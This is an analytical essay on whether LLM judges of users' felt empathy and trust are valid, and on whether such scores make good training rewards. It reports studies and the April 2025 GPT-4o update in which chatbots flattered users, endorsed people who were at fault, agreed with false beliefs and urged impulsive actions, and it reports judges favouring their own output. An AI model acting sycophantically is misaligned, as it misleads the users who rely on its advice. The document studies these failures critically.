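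The formula assumes that the errors simply add to the true values and errors in the scores are unrelated to errors in the ratings. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that under other conditions, error can raise a correlation as well as lower it. Error could raise a dialogue judge's correlation with human ratings if, for example, one crowdworker rates every chatbot generously and types with many exclamation marks. If some of his dialogues are in the training data, the judge could learn to connect his style with high ratings and reproduce his generosity in its scores for his test dialogues. In the experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, the same 32 people each talked to all 25 systems, so the judge could have learned such habits.

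The minimum of 0.79 is approximate because the formula strictly applies to ordinary (Pearson) correlations, while the figures for the judge are rank correlations. *The reliability paradox* provides a precedent for using the formula with rank correlations.

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling gives an unstable estimate of how well a judge would correlate with perfect ratings, so a developer can't rely on it to defend a mediocre judge. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, corrected estimates of a true correlation of 0.80 ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though no correlation can exceed 1.

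High reliability would not prove validity either. Contreras had each of the 25 models answer a 300-item questionnaire about its own behaviour 30 times. The answers formed five scales with reliabilities of at least 0.93, but the scales' average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behaviour was 0.09. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14.

### Edits that should change the score and edits that should not

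A more direct way to test a judge is to edit what it scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two requirements: the verdict should survive an edit that preserves the quality in question, and it should change after a small edit that alters that quality. They measure each with a probability:

S = P(same verdict after an edit that preserves the quality)

R = P(different verdict after an edit that alters the quality)

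S stands for invariance and R for sensitivity. A judge that gives every dialogue a 7 has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, and the reverse is true of a judge that changes its verdict after any edit. Both would average 0.5, so a reader who saw only the combined score could not distinguish them from each other or from a mediocre judge that does respond to the quality.

Chen and colleagues tried this on scientific claims, where the quality was whether a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Edits that altered this quality included changing "some" to "all", deleting "may", and omitting the conditions under which a result held. Edits meant to preserve it reordered clauses, changed the formatting or made the wording more formal. One language model wrote the edits and another, from a different family, checked them. Three people then compared all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence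 had been edited, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. The researchers kept 246 pairs in which the edit had altered the claim as intended and 96 in which it had not.

Seven prompted language models graded the sentences, and their grades were converted into verdicts using cut-offs that gave every judge an invariance of at least 0.90. On average, the judges almost always kept the same verdict when they should have (invariance 0.945), but missed about two-thirds of the real changes (sensitivity 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 0.561, and the lowest was 0.093. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

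These were prompted models, mostly small or inexpensive ones, so the figures cannot be carried over to a fine-tuned reward model or to the strongest current systems. They are still relevant to Mira's low trust rating, which came from the word "always". Chen and colleagues' edits included replacing "often" with "always", and edits of that type changed the verdict in about 45% of cases. A trust judge that scores "often works" and "always works" the same cannot be responding to what bothered Mira.

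For empathy, a test might start from a reply such as "Nerves before an interview are normal. What worries you most about it?"

| Edited reply | What changed | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| "It's normal to be nervous before an interview. What worries you most about it?" | Only the phrasing | Stay about the same |
| "Nerves before an interview are normal. What time do you have to leave?" | The question is no longer about her worries | Fall |
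| "Nerves before an interview are silly. What worries you most about it?" | The reply dismisses the feeling | Fall |

All four replies are fluent, similar in length and end with a question. A judge that tracks only those features would score them alike.

The test needs some adapting for dialogue impressions. Almost any edit will slightly shift a reward model's output, so the researcher has to decide in advance how large a shift counts as a change, and should check its direction. The list of harmless edits also has to change. More formal wording leaves a scientific claim intact, but "Nervousness prior to an interview is commonplace" sounds colder than the original. Chen and colleagues note that the same edit can be harmless under one criterion but not another.

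Adding "I get nervous too" could make a reply easier to relate to, which should then raise its score on the Japanese empathy item, but the addition doesn't obviously show more understanding of Mira.

Whole conversations are harder to edit than sentences. If an edit makes the chatbot ask Mira when she has to leave, her next message about salary no longer makes sense. A researcher could edit only the last reply, which might have little effect on the overall impression, or edit an earlier one and rewrite everything after it. Since the quality is something users feel, the right verdict also depends on how users would react to each version. Trying one version could affect how Mira reacts to the other, so different people would have to try them.

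### Reliability statistics that depend on the dialogues

Some reliability statistics need only a judge's own verdicts, but they can reflect the material being scored more than the judge, as Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, 4.72% of the judge's verdicts were wrong.

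The first statistic, KR-20, measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no errors would therefore have scored about the same, so the 0.52 can't be read as the judge's reliability. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers varied more in quality.

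The other two statistics are the dependability index, which compares the answers' distances from the pass mark with and without measurement error, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates how often a result would match the one from a much larger pool of checklist items. Neither estimates how often the judge makes the right pass-or-fail decision. At four different pass marks, the judge's decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, but even for the error-free verdicts, the dependability index was only 0.54 to 0.68 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy 0.75 to 0.85.

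A judge's correlation with users' ratings also depends on how much those ratings vary. Suppose a judge's score is the user's rating plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation is about 0.89 if the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, but only about 0.45 if they have a standard deviation of half a point. Ratings in the Japanese data varied widely, with average trust ranging from 2.22 to 6.00 among the chatbots that Sugiyama and colleagues fine-tuned on a single kind of conversation. A developer choosing between two good versions of one chatbot would see a much narrower range and should expect a lower correlation. Reporting the spread of the ratings beside each correlation would help readers interpret it.

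Zhu concludes that any statement about the judge itself requires either correct labels or a study that varies the judge's instructions. Correct labels show which way a judge errs. This judge accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked but rejected only 0.1% of those it contained. Dialogue impressions have no such answer key, because the meaning of the ratings is itself in question. A prompted judge's instructions can be varied, which would show whether its scores depend on the phrasing, but a judge can give the same score under every phrasing and still be measuring likeability.

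### Cost and usefulness

One objection is that few teams can do this much testing. Chen and colleagues needed 1,434 human judgements for one quality. Repeating that for all twelve dialogue impressions would take over 17,000, and the researchers did not run one of their own planned experiments because it required another round of human labelling. Perhaps most developers only want to predict which of several chatbots users will prefer. Cronbach and Meehl accept using a test for prediction alone. They write that an employer need not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on a block test predicts something the employer does care about.

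This is a good defence of a judge that ranks chatbots similar to those in its test data, for users similar to those who gave the ratings. The developer can describe the score as a predicted answer to a particular item. The defence is weaker for unfamiliar chatbots, because the measured correlation may no longer apply and the developer then needs some idea of what the score responds to. Training on the score creates a further problem. Chen and colleagues point out that a model in training may exploit differences its judge cannot detect. For example, if a judge scores "often works" and "always works" alike, training on that score will not steer a chatbot away from saying "always works".

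A smaller test may be enough to find serious faults. With fifty edited pairs on which people agree, a researcher could estimate sensitivity to within about 14 percentage points, which is crude but enough to distinguish a judge that detects a third of the changes from one that detects most of them. Three people could label the pairs for one impression with 150 judgements in total.

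## The view that felt empathy and trust are the wrong thing to reward

People who hold this third view would not train a chatbot on a judge's scores even if the judge passed every test of validity and always gave the score that the user would have given. Their reason is that how a conversation feels to a user can differ from how much it helps her.

Imagine Mira returns to the chatbot after her interview. She falsely told the firm that she had a better offer elsewhere, and the firm has now asked to see it. She asks whether she did anything wrong. In one version, the chatbot replies that it took courage to stand up for her worth, that everyone exaggerates in negotiations, and that she has nothing to apologise for. In another, it replies that the pressure must have been awful, but that the firm will probably find out and she should admit today that there is no other offer.

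Mira rates the first reply 9 for empathy and 9 for trust, and the second 7 and 6. A perfect judge would predict exactly these ratings, so training on its scores would favour the first reply, even though Mira would be better off following the second.

Mira reports how much she trusts the system. Its trustworthiness is whether relying on it is warranted, which here depends on whether its advice is sound. Similarly, she can feel supported without being helped. More careful questions would not solve this problem. Mira asked for advice because she did not know the answer, so she can judge the advice's soundness only from clues such as tone and confidence. She could give a better-informed rating a week later, but in the data behind Yoshida and colleagues' judge, users filled in the questionnaire straight after the chat.

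This argument matters little if the more soothing reply is usually also the better one. It needs evidence that the more soothing reply is worse often enough to matter, and that users still prefer it in those cases.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Some of this evidence comes from research on sycophancy, which means agreeing with users too much or flattering them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how common it is. The eleven language models tested endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the posters 51% of the time, although the community had judged all of them to be at fault.

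The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said the poster was not in the wrong, praised their intention to clean up, and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or faulted their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how many points the sycophantic replies changed each answer. Trust was rated from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

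| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone also varied | Imagined dispute, stated source also varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morality | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
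| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A judge that predicted these answers perfectly would score the sycophantic replies higher on both kinds of trust. The differences are modest, at around half a point, but all in the same direction. The questionnaire items, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list in a preprint with the same title, include whether the system "is truthful" and "is dependable". Participants were therefore asked about trustworthiness but could only answer with their impression of it.

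According to the preprint, one chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Both were therefore biased, and nobody had established who was right in the participants' real conflicts. The live experiment shows that a chatbot can shift people's judgement, but not that the shift was a mistake. The imagined disputes are better evidence of a mistake, since the forum had found the poster at fault. None of the experiments included a neutral or tactfully critical chatbot, so people may prefer flattery to condemnation and still rate candid, kind advice as highly as flattery.

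The first experiment varied tone separately from content, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The damage came from endorsing the user's behaviour, which a chatbot can do in any tone. Stanford University (2026) notes in a news report on the work that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, and the model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective about as often as the critical one. Users don't seem to recognise flattery, so it would be hard to fix this by asking them to mark it down.

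The findings prompted an exchange in *Science* in July 2026. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted them in a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, and called sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training signals that come from users (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2026). Cheng and colleagues conceded in reply that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute. Close friends might side with the user more or less often, and nobody has measured which. The choice of baseline affects how excessive the models' agreement looks, but not the finding that people trusted the agreeable replies more.

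### Training on users' own reactions

Cheng and colleagues did not train a chatbot on their participants' ratings, but Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) did something close to that with simulated users in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in conversations with characters played by a second language model. At the end of each conversation, the second model scored its character's emotional state, and this score was the reward. The score defined what the simulated user felt, so it could not be wrong in the way that a judge of real people's feelings can be.

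Some of the characters privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the chatbot could not see which ones. Zhang and colleagues varied only the share of these validation-seekers, from 0 to 50%, and tested the trained chatbots on 1,000 posts from the same Reddit forum. The forum's community had found half of the posters at fault.

Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised this figure by 3 to 4 points. Asking to be told if they were wrong hardly helped at-fault posters. Endorsement rose by 11 points among those who asked and by 13 points among those who did not.

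The model might have lost its ability to tell who was at fault, or it might have become readier to endorse everyone. Signal detection theory separates the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the share of blameless posters the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower c means that it endorses people more readily. The untrained model had H = 0.61 and F = 0.34, which gives d′ ≈ 0.69 and c ≈ 0.07. With 50% validation-seekers, the estimated effects imply d′ ≈ 0.81 and c ≈ −0.39, which corresponds to endorsing about 79% of blameless posters and 49% of at-fault ones. The model could still tell the groups apart at least as well as before, but it endorsed everyone more readily, including people who never wanted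 validation.

In a further test, especially relevant to dialogue judges, Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with another model's rating of the whole conversation from 1 to 10. That model was not given the characters' private wishes or emotion scores, and its instructions did not mention agreement. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% still increased endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion score. The conversation included the users' reactions, which is probably how their wish for validation affected the reward.

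The experiment used simulated users and one small model, with a partial replication on another, and nobody has run it with real people. One result also favours rewarding feelings. When no users wanted validation, training on their feelings left endorsement of at-fault posters at 34 to 36%, about where it started. The danger of such a reward therefore depends on what users want, and a developer would need to know how many want to be told they are right.

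### Warmth and factual errors

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) uses questions with known answers rather than judgments of whether someone behaved badly, which are partly a matter of opinion. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style. GPT-4o was instructed to reassure users and validate their feelings while keeping all factual details unchanged, according to the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine, and requests to promote conspiracy theories.

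The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.)

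Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the training data, so Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher, so the training process alone did not explain the warm models' mistakes. Reply length did not explain them either, since it accounted for less than half a point of the gap.

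In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation. They rebuilt the data set with about ten times as many conversations and added a version in which the replies kept their original tone. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues' figures are averages over their three models.

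| Test | Ibrahim and colleagues, warm | Shi and colleagues, warm | Shi and colleagues, original tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −4.9 | −7 | −7 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −8.4 | −6 | −7 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | −8.6 | −5 | −5 |
| Disinformation requests (MASK) | −5.4 | +5 | −3 |

In the rebuttal's data, training on conversations in their original tone lowered accuracy as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between long, casual training conversations and short factual test questions. Their result is a serious challenge to the view that warmth itself causes the loss of accuracy after warmth training.

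It does not explain why the cold models in the earlier study stayed accurate, since they learned from the same conversations as the warm ones. Perhaps such training harms larger models less. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, while the cold-tuned models were Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Or perhaps a concise style protects accuracy, in which case the cold models were not a neutral comparison. An experiment with warm, cold and unaltered replies on the same models would help separate these explanations.

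Some of Shi and colleagues' other results fit the rebuttal less well. They built a smaller training set that covered the same subjects as the tests, and wrote every reply in a warm tone. On the disinformation test, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, all three models became less honest, by 23, 9 and 13 points. They didn't run a version in the original tone, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from the warmth.

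Both studies trained models to imitate warm text, and neither used people's impressions as a reward. Their results are relevant to an impression judge only if chatbots trained on its scores also become warmer in this way.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

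On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI said the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift.

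Before the release, a small number of users had tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated test results also looked good, though none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The reward in this case used thumbs ratings from users, not an empathy judge. A thumbs-up applies to a single reply and can mean that it was correct, funny or quick, while a dialogue impression covers a whole conversation. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the thumbs signal. The case therefore can't establish whether rewarding felt empathy or trust makes a chatbot sycophantic, or how large the effect would be. But it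 shows that a model can please the users who try it and still behave in ways its developer considers harmful.

OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help with advice like Mira's, where the consequences become clear within days. But people may never learn that a medical answer was wrong or that an apology would have saved a friendship.

### The value of feeling supported

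One reply is that feeling supported is often what a person wants. When Mira could not sleep before her interview, she had made no mistake for the chatbot to correct. If she felt understood and calmed down, the conversation had worked, and her rating was a fair measure of that. The same is true of much of the casual chat about hobbies that Yoshida and colleagues used to train their judge. A user who enjoyed talking about photography has little reason to care whether the enjoyment was warranted.

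*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes the related criticism that measures of sycophancy ignore its overlap with behaviour people want, such as empathy and validation. A developer who removes everything that looks like agreement could end up with a cold chatbot. *FIGS* (2026) offers evidence that this happens. It scored eight models for sycophancy in 390 conversations, and for coldness in another 110 where some validation was appropriate. The models were often sycophantic, but all but one were cold in at most 5.5% of cases. Adding a "factual" prompt reduced sycophancy in every model but also made models too cold, and about half of the new failures were severe.

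This is a good reason to keep felt support in the reward, but a weaker reason to make it the whole reward, because the chatbot does not know in advance which users only want comfort. Zhang and colleagues' chatbot learned to comfort everyone. When they told it during training what each user wanted, it endorsed nearly all the validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Such a chatbot would satisfy more users, but it would still have given Mira the first reply if she had wanted reassurance.

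### Rewarding warmth and accuracy together

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on a reward that covers both warmth and accuracy. In its simplest form this is a weighted average:

reward = w · F + (1 − w) · A

where F is the predicted feeling and A is a score for how sound the advice is. Averaging Mira's two ratings gives F = 9 for the flattering reply and 6.5 for the candid one. Suppose someone who knows about hiring scores the advice 2 and 9. With equal weights the candid reply wins by 7.75 to 5.5, but once w exceeds about 0.74, the flattering one wins. A combined reward can therefore go wrong merely because a developer adds another signal that favours pleasant replies, which is roughly what OpenAI describes. It would be safer to reward warmth only when the advice passes a check.

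Both designs need a source for A. Trivia and medical exams have answer keys, but Mira's problem does not.

There is little evidence that such a reward avoids the trade-off. In a single preliminary run, Shi and colleagues trained a model on a prompted judge's scores, mostly for empathy, with less weight on clarity, objectivity and accuracy. The model's score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, and its maths and medical results held up. However, its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 35% to 29%, even though the reward included the judge's estimate of accuracy. Its honesty score also fell by 6 points, but that test has only 125 questions, so the drop amounts to seven or eight answers and could easily be chance. Nobody in these studies tried the more direct remedy of a reward that combines people's ratings of empathy with checks against correct answers.

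Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the reward by penalising endorsement. The same penalty lowered endorsement in one training run and raised it in another, so they do not recommend it. They suggest auditing the mix of users instead, or adding users who reward a chatbot for challenging them.

Varying the tone by subject looks somewhat more promising. Shi and colleagues also trained three models on replies that were direct for maths, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. All three were more honest than the uniformly warm models, by between 7 and 29 points, but less empathetic on most of the researchers' measures. Some of the trade-off therefore remained, and all three still gave the sycophantic answer over 90% of the time.

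### Using the judge as a warning

A developer could also keep the judge out of training and use it to look for misplaced trust. If it predicts a 9 for trust in a reply whose advice is poor, such as the flattering reply to Mira, then users are likely to rely on that poor advice. For this purpose, the judge's predictions need to agree closely with users' ratings, even when users trust a reply they shouldn't.

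The judge's scores alone cannot provide this warning, because a trust score can be high whether or not the trust is deserved. Measures of warmth have a similar limitation. When Zhang and colleagues applied a standard measure of validation to the same replies, scores did not rise noticeably for their trained chatbots, although those chatbots endorsed at-fault posters 6 to 25 points more often. The measure counted most warm replies as validating even when they also pointed out the poster's fault. A scale of emotional intelligence also missed the change. A separate test revealed it by measuring how often the chatbot sided with people who were at fault and had asked for the truth.

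## Whether a language model's labels can replace people's ratings

A developer who has no user ratings can train the judge on labels written by a language model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that such labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The judge then learns to predict the language model's labels, so how well it predicts people's ratings depends largely on how closely those labels match them.

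### From a rubric to a reward model

The method was first used for harmlessness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model choose between replies to harmful requests. They trained one reward model on both its choices and people's choices about helpfulness. About ten written principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels about harm that developers had been collecting.

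Lee and colleagues described the labelling in more detail. Applied to empathy, their procedure has five steps:

1. Write a rubric that says what counts as empathetic, with rated examples if they help.
2. Give the labelling model the rubric, a conversation and two candidate replies, and ask which reply is better. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers.
3. Read off the probabilities that the model gives to the answers "1" and "2", and rescale them so that they add up to 1.
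4. Swap the order of the replies, ask again, and average the two results. Language models tend to favour a reply because of its position, and small models do so most.
5. Fit the reward model to the averaged probabilities.

Suppose reply A asks Mira what worries her and reply B lists breathing exercises. The labelling model gives A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so the label is p = 0.6. Training then minimises

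−[p · log σ(d) + (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(d))]

where d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, which means a lead of about 0.4 points for A. A person who simply picks A supplies p = 1, and the formula becomes the ordinary one for comparisons.

Comparing pairs works better for single replies than for whole conversations, because two conversations rarely contain the same user messages. The labelling model can instead score each dialogue separately. Lee and colleagues did this for single replies by taking the model's probabilities for the scores 1 to 10, rescaling them to add up to 1, and using them to compute the average score. The rescaling corrects for answers that begin with a word, a correction missing from Yoshida and colleagues' prompted baseline. Lee and colleagues used these scores directly as rewards, but a developer could also train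 a judge to predict them by minimising squared error.

The best early evidence for model-written labels comes from comparing models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, human evaluators preferred models trained on AI labels to a baseline trained on neither 63% of the time, against 64% for models trained on human labels. For summaries, the figures were 71% and 73%. Models trained on AI labels gave harmless replies 88% of the time, against 76% for those trained on human labels. None of these tasks measured how a conversation felt to the person in it, and a model that is good at spotting harmful replies may not be good at predicting trust.

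*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but with little bias, and AI feedback as having little noise but more bias. Collecting more AI labels won't remove the bias, because a labelling model that overrates cheerful advice will keep overrating it however many dialogues it labels.

### Why matching the labels is not enough

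Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of a = 0.95 with the labels on new dialogues, and the labels have a correlation of b = 0.41 with users' ratings, which is what GPT-3.5 achieved for empathy in the Japanese data. A developer might be tempted to report the 0.95. But the judge's correlation with people can lie anywhere within

a·b ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which here is 0.39 ± 0.28, or about 0.10 to 0.67.

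The formula comes from geometry, because a correlation behaves like the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The judge's correlation of 0.95 with the labels corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and the labels' correlation of 0.41 with people's ratings corresponds to about 66 degrees. The angle between the judge's scores and people's ratings is then between about 48 and 84 degrees, so their correlation is between about 0.10 and 0.67. The same limits hold for Spearman correlations, as long as all three correlations come from the same dialogues.

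The judge is in the middle, at 0.39, if its differences from the labels are unrelated to people's ratings. It can do better than the labels if training averages out the labelling model's random errors, such as giving the same chat a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. It does worse if it misses the part of the labels that reflects what people care about, for example because it is too small to detect tact.

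A judge that copies the labels perfectly has a correlation of exactly 0.41 with people's ratings, so raising a, the judge's correlation with the labels, from 0.95 to 1 removes the uncertainty without making the judge good. Better labels help much more. If b, the labels' correlation with people's ratings, is 0.80 and a is 0.95, the judge's correlation with people's ratings is between 0.57 and 0.95.

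### How models and people rated the same dialogues

We can estimate b for empathy, or something close to it, from several 2026 studies. In *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote short Japanese exchanges between a patient with a chronic illness and a supporter. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model, rated 100 exchanges from each system on a scale from 1 to 5. Three crowd workers also rated each exchange. The table shows the results for general empathy, including the correlation between Gemini's and the crowd's ratings for each system.

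| System that wrote the exchanges | Gemini's average | Crowd's average | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | – |
| DeepSeek (distilled, 32B) | 4.25 | 4.04 | 0.72 |
| LLM-jp, fine-tuned | 2.47 | 3.27 | 0.61 |
| Swallow, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.46 |

Gemini gave every GPT-o3-pro exchange a 5, so its labels for them can't be correlated with people's ratings. A judge trained on those 100 labels would do best by always predicting 5 and would not learn which exchanges people found warmer. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores bunch at the top of the scale. It is a particular problem for developers of good chatbots, whose dialogues are all near the top. Gemini also rated GPT-o3-pro and DeepSeek three-quarters of a point apart on empathy, while the crowd rated them equally empathetic.

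She and colleagues read the exchanges that Gemini and the crowd rated most differently. Gemini's explanations focused on politeness, accuracy and constructive advice, whereas the crowd workers seemed to want the supporter to acknowledge the patient's distress. For instance, GPT-o3-pro pointed out a patient's mistake and added that it was not too late to correct it. A judge trained on Gemini's labels could learn to reward such replies as empathetic.

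Expert raters agreed with a model even less. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated counselling dialogues in the style of motivational interviewing, which helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two raters with backgrounds in clinical psychology scored 120 of the dialogues, 20 from each of six models, and GPT-5-Nano scored the same ones. Its empathy scores had a correlation of 0.01 with the experts' scores.

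The experts' empathy ratings were partly responsible, because they averaged 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5 for two of the six models, which left little variation to predict. These high ratings don't explain everything, because the two experts agreed well with each other on whether the therapist followed the method (weighted kappa 0.79), yet GPT-5-Nano's correlation with them was still only 0.11. Meng and colleagues describe the model's scores on this quality as uniformly high. Its correlation with the experts was higher, at 0.43, on whether the conversation made progress, perhaps because progress is easier to see in a transcript.

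A model can also look better than it is when people's ratings are close to the maximum. In *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o rated emotional-support dialogues for memory, personalisation and emotional support. The researchers compared its ratings with human ones on 30 dialogue examples, but don't say who the raters were. For one chatbot, GPT-4o gave exactly the same score as people 86.7% of the time, yet the Spearman correlation was 0.20. For a second version of the chatbot, exact agreement was lower, at 70%, but the correlation was 0.61. The researchers attribute the first chatbot's low correlation to people's ratings being close to the maximum. If people give 27 of 30 dialogues a 5, a model that always gives a 5 agrees with them 90% of the time but cannot identify the three that were worse.

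*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* reports the most favourable result. Three graduate-level researchers rated 70 dialogues between chatbots and simulated users, and the Spearman correlation between their average ratings and GPT-4o's scores was 0.65 for empathy, 0.54 for respectful tone and 0.34 for ethical guidance. Agreement was probably helped by the wide range of chatbots, from a weak three-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, which made the dialogues differ a lot in quality. It probably also helped that the researchers used the same rubric and prompts as GPT-4o. The 0.65 therefore measures agreement about how to apply a rubric more than agreement about how a chat felt.

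None of the human raters in these four studies had taken part in the conversations. The closest figure for users' own ratings is the 0.369 that Suh and colleagues found for GPT-4o. The labelling models were all small or are now dated, so a stronger current model might do better. A developer would still have to measure this, since b evidently depends on the dialogues, raters and rubric as well as the model.

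### Preference for a model's own writing

When GPT-4o had access to a simulated user's earlier sessions in *ES-MemEval*, it rated its own dialogues 5.00 on all three qualities. These ratings may be accurate, or they may reflect self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own output too highly. If they do, a judge trained on them would learn the same bias.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how much more often a model wrongly passes its own failures than those of unrelated models. A model that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of the others has a ratio of 1.5, while equal rates give a ratio of 1. On HealthBench, a test of medical chats with yes-or-no criteria, the ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5 but only 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, which passed its own failures less often than those of other models.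 Self-preference shifted some models' overall scores by up to 10 points. It affected criteria about communication more than those about accuracy, which suggests that empathy labels may be vulnerable too. However, the reference verdicts on HealthBench came from a vote among five language models, so the ratio there measures disagreement with other models rather than with people.

Much of what researchers have called self-preference may be ordinary error. A model that gets a question wrong is often also bad at choosing between answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer for that reason alone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the model's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. If the first model chose the replacement just as often, authorship made no difference. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4%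 of the measured self-preference was beyond what this control produced.

The control removed about 89% of the effect on objective tasks such as mathematics and coding, but 79% on open-ended instructions and 68% on truthfulness questions. Like open-ended instructions, empathy has no answer key, so more of the effect might remain there. Roytburg and colleagues used other language models to decide which open-ended answers were worse, and they recommend human labels for future work.

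*PRIMEAPE* (2026) includes language models' labels for several languages. It measures how much more a model favours a related model's replies than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. The difference was positive for most pairs of related models and most criteria. Most of the twelve judges also favoured longer replies more than people did, so training on their labels could teach a judge to reward length.

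Hiding which model wrote an answer does not stop a model from favouring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers without seeing names ranked its own more favourably than outside models did. Answers from the same model family gained about as much. Unexpectedly, revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, by about eight percent.

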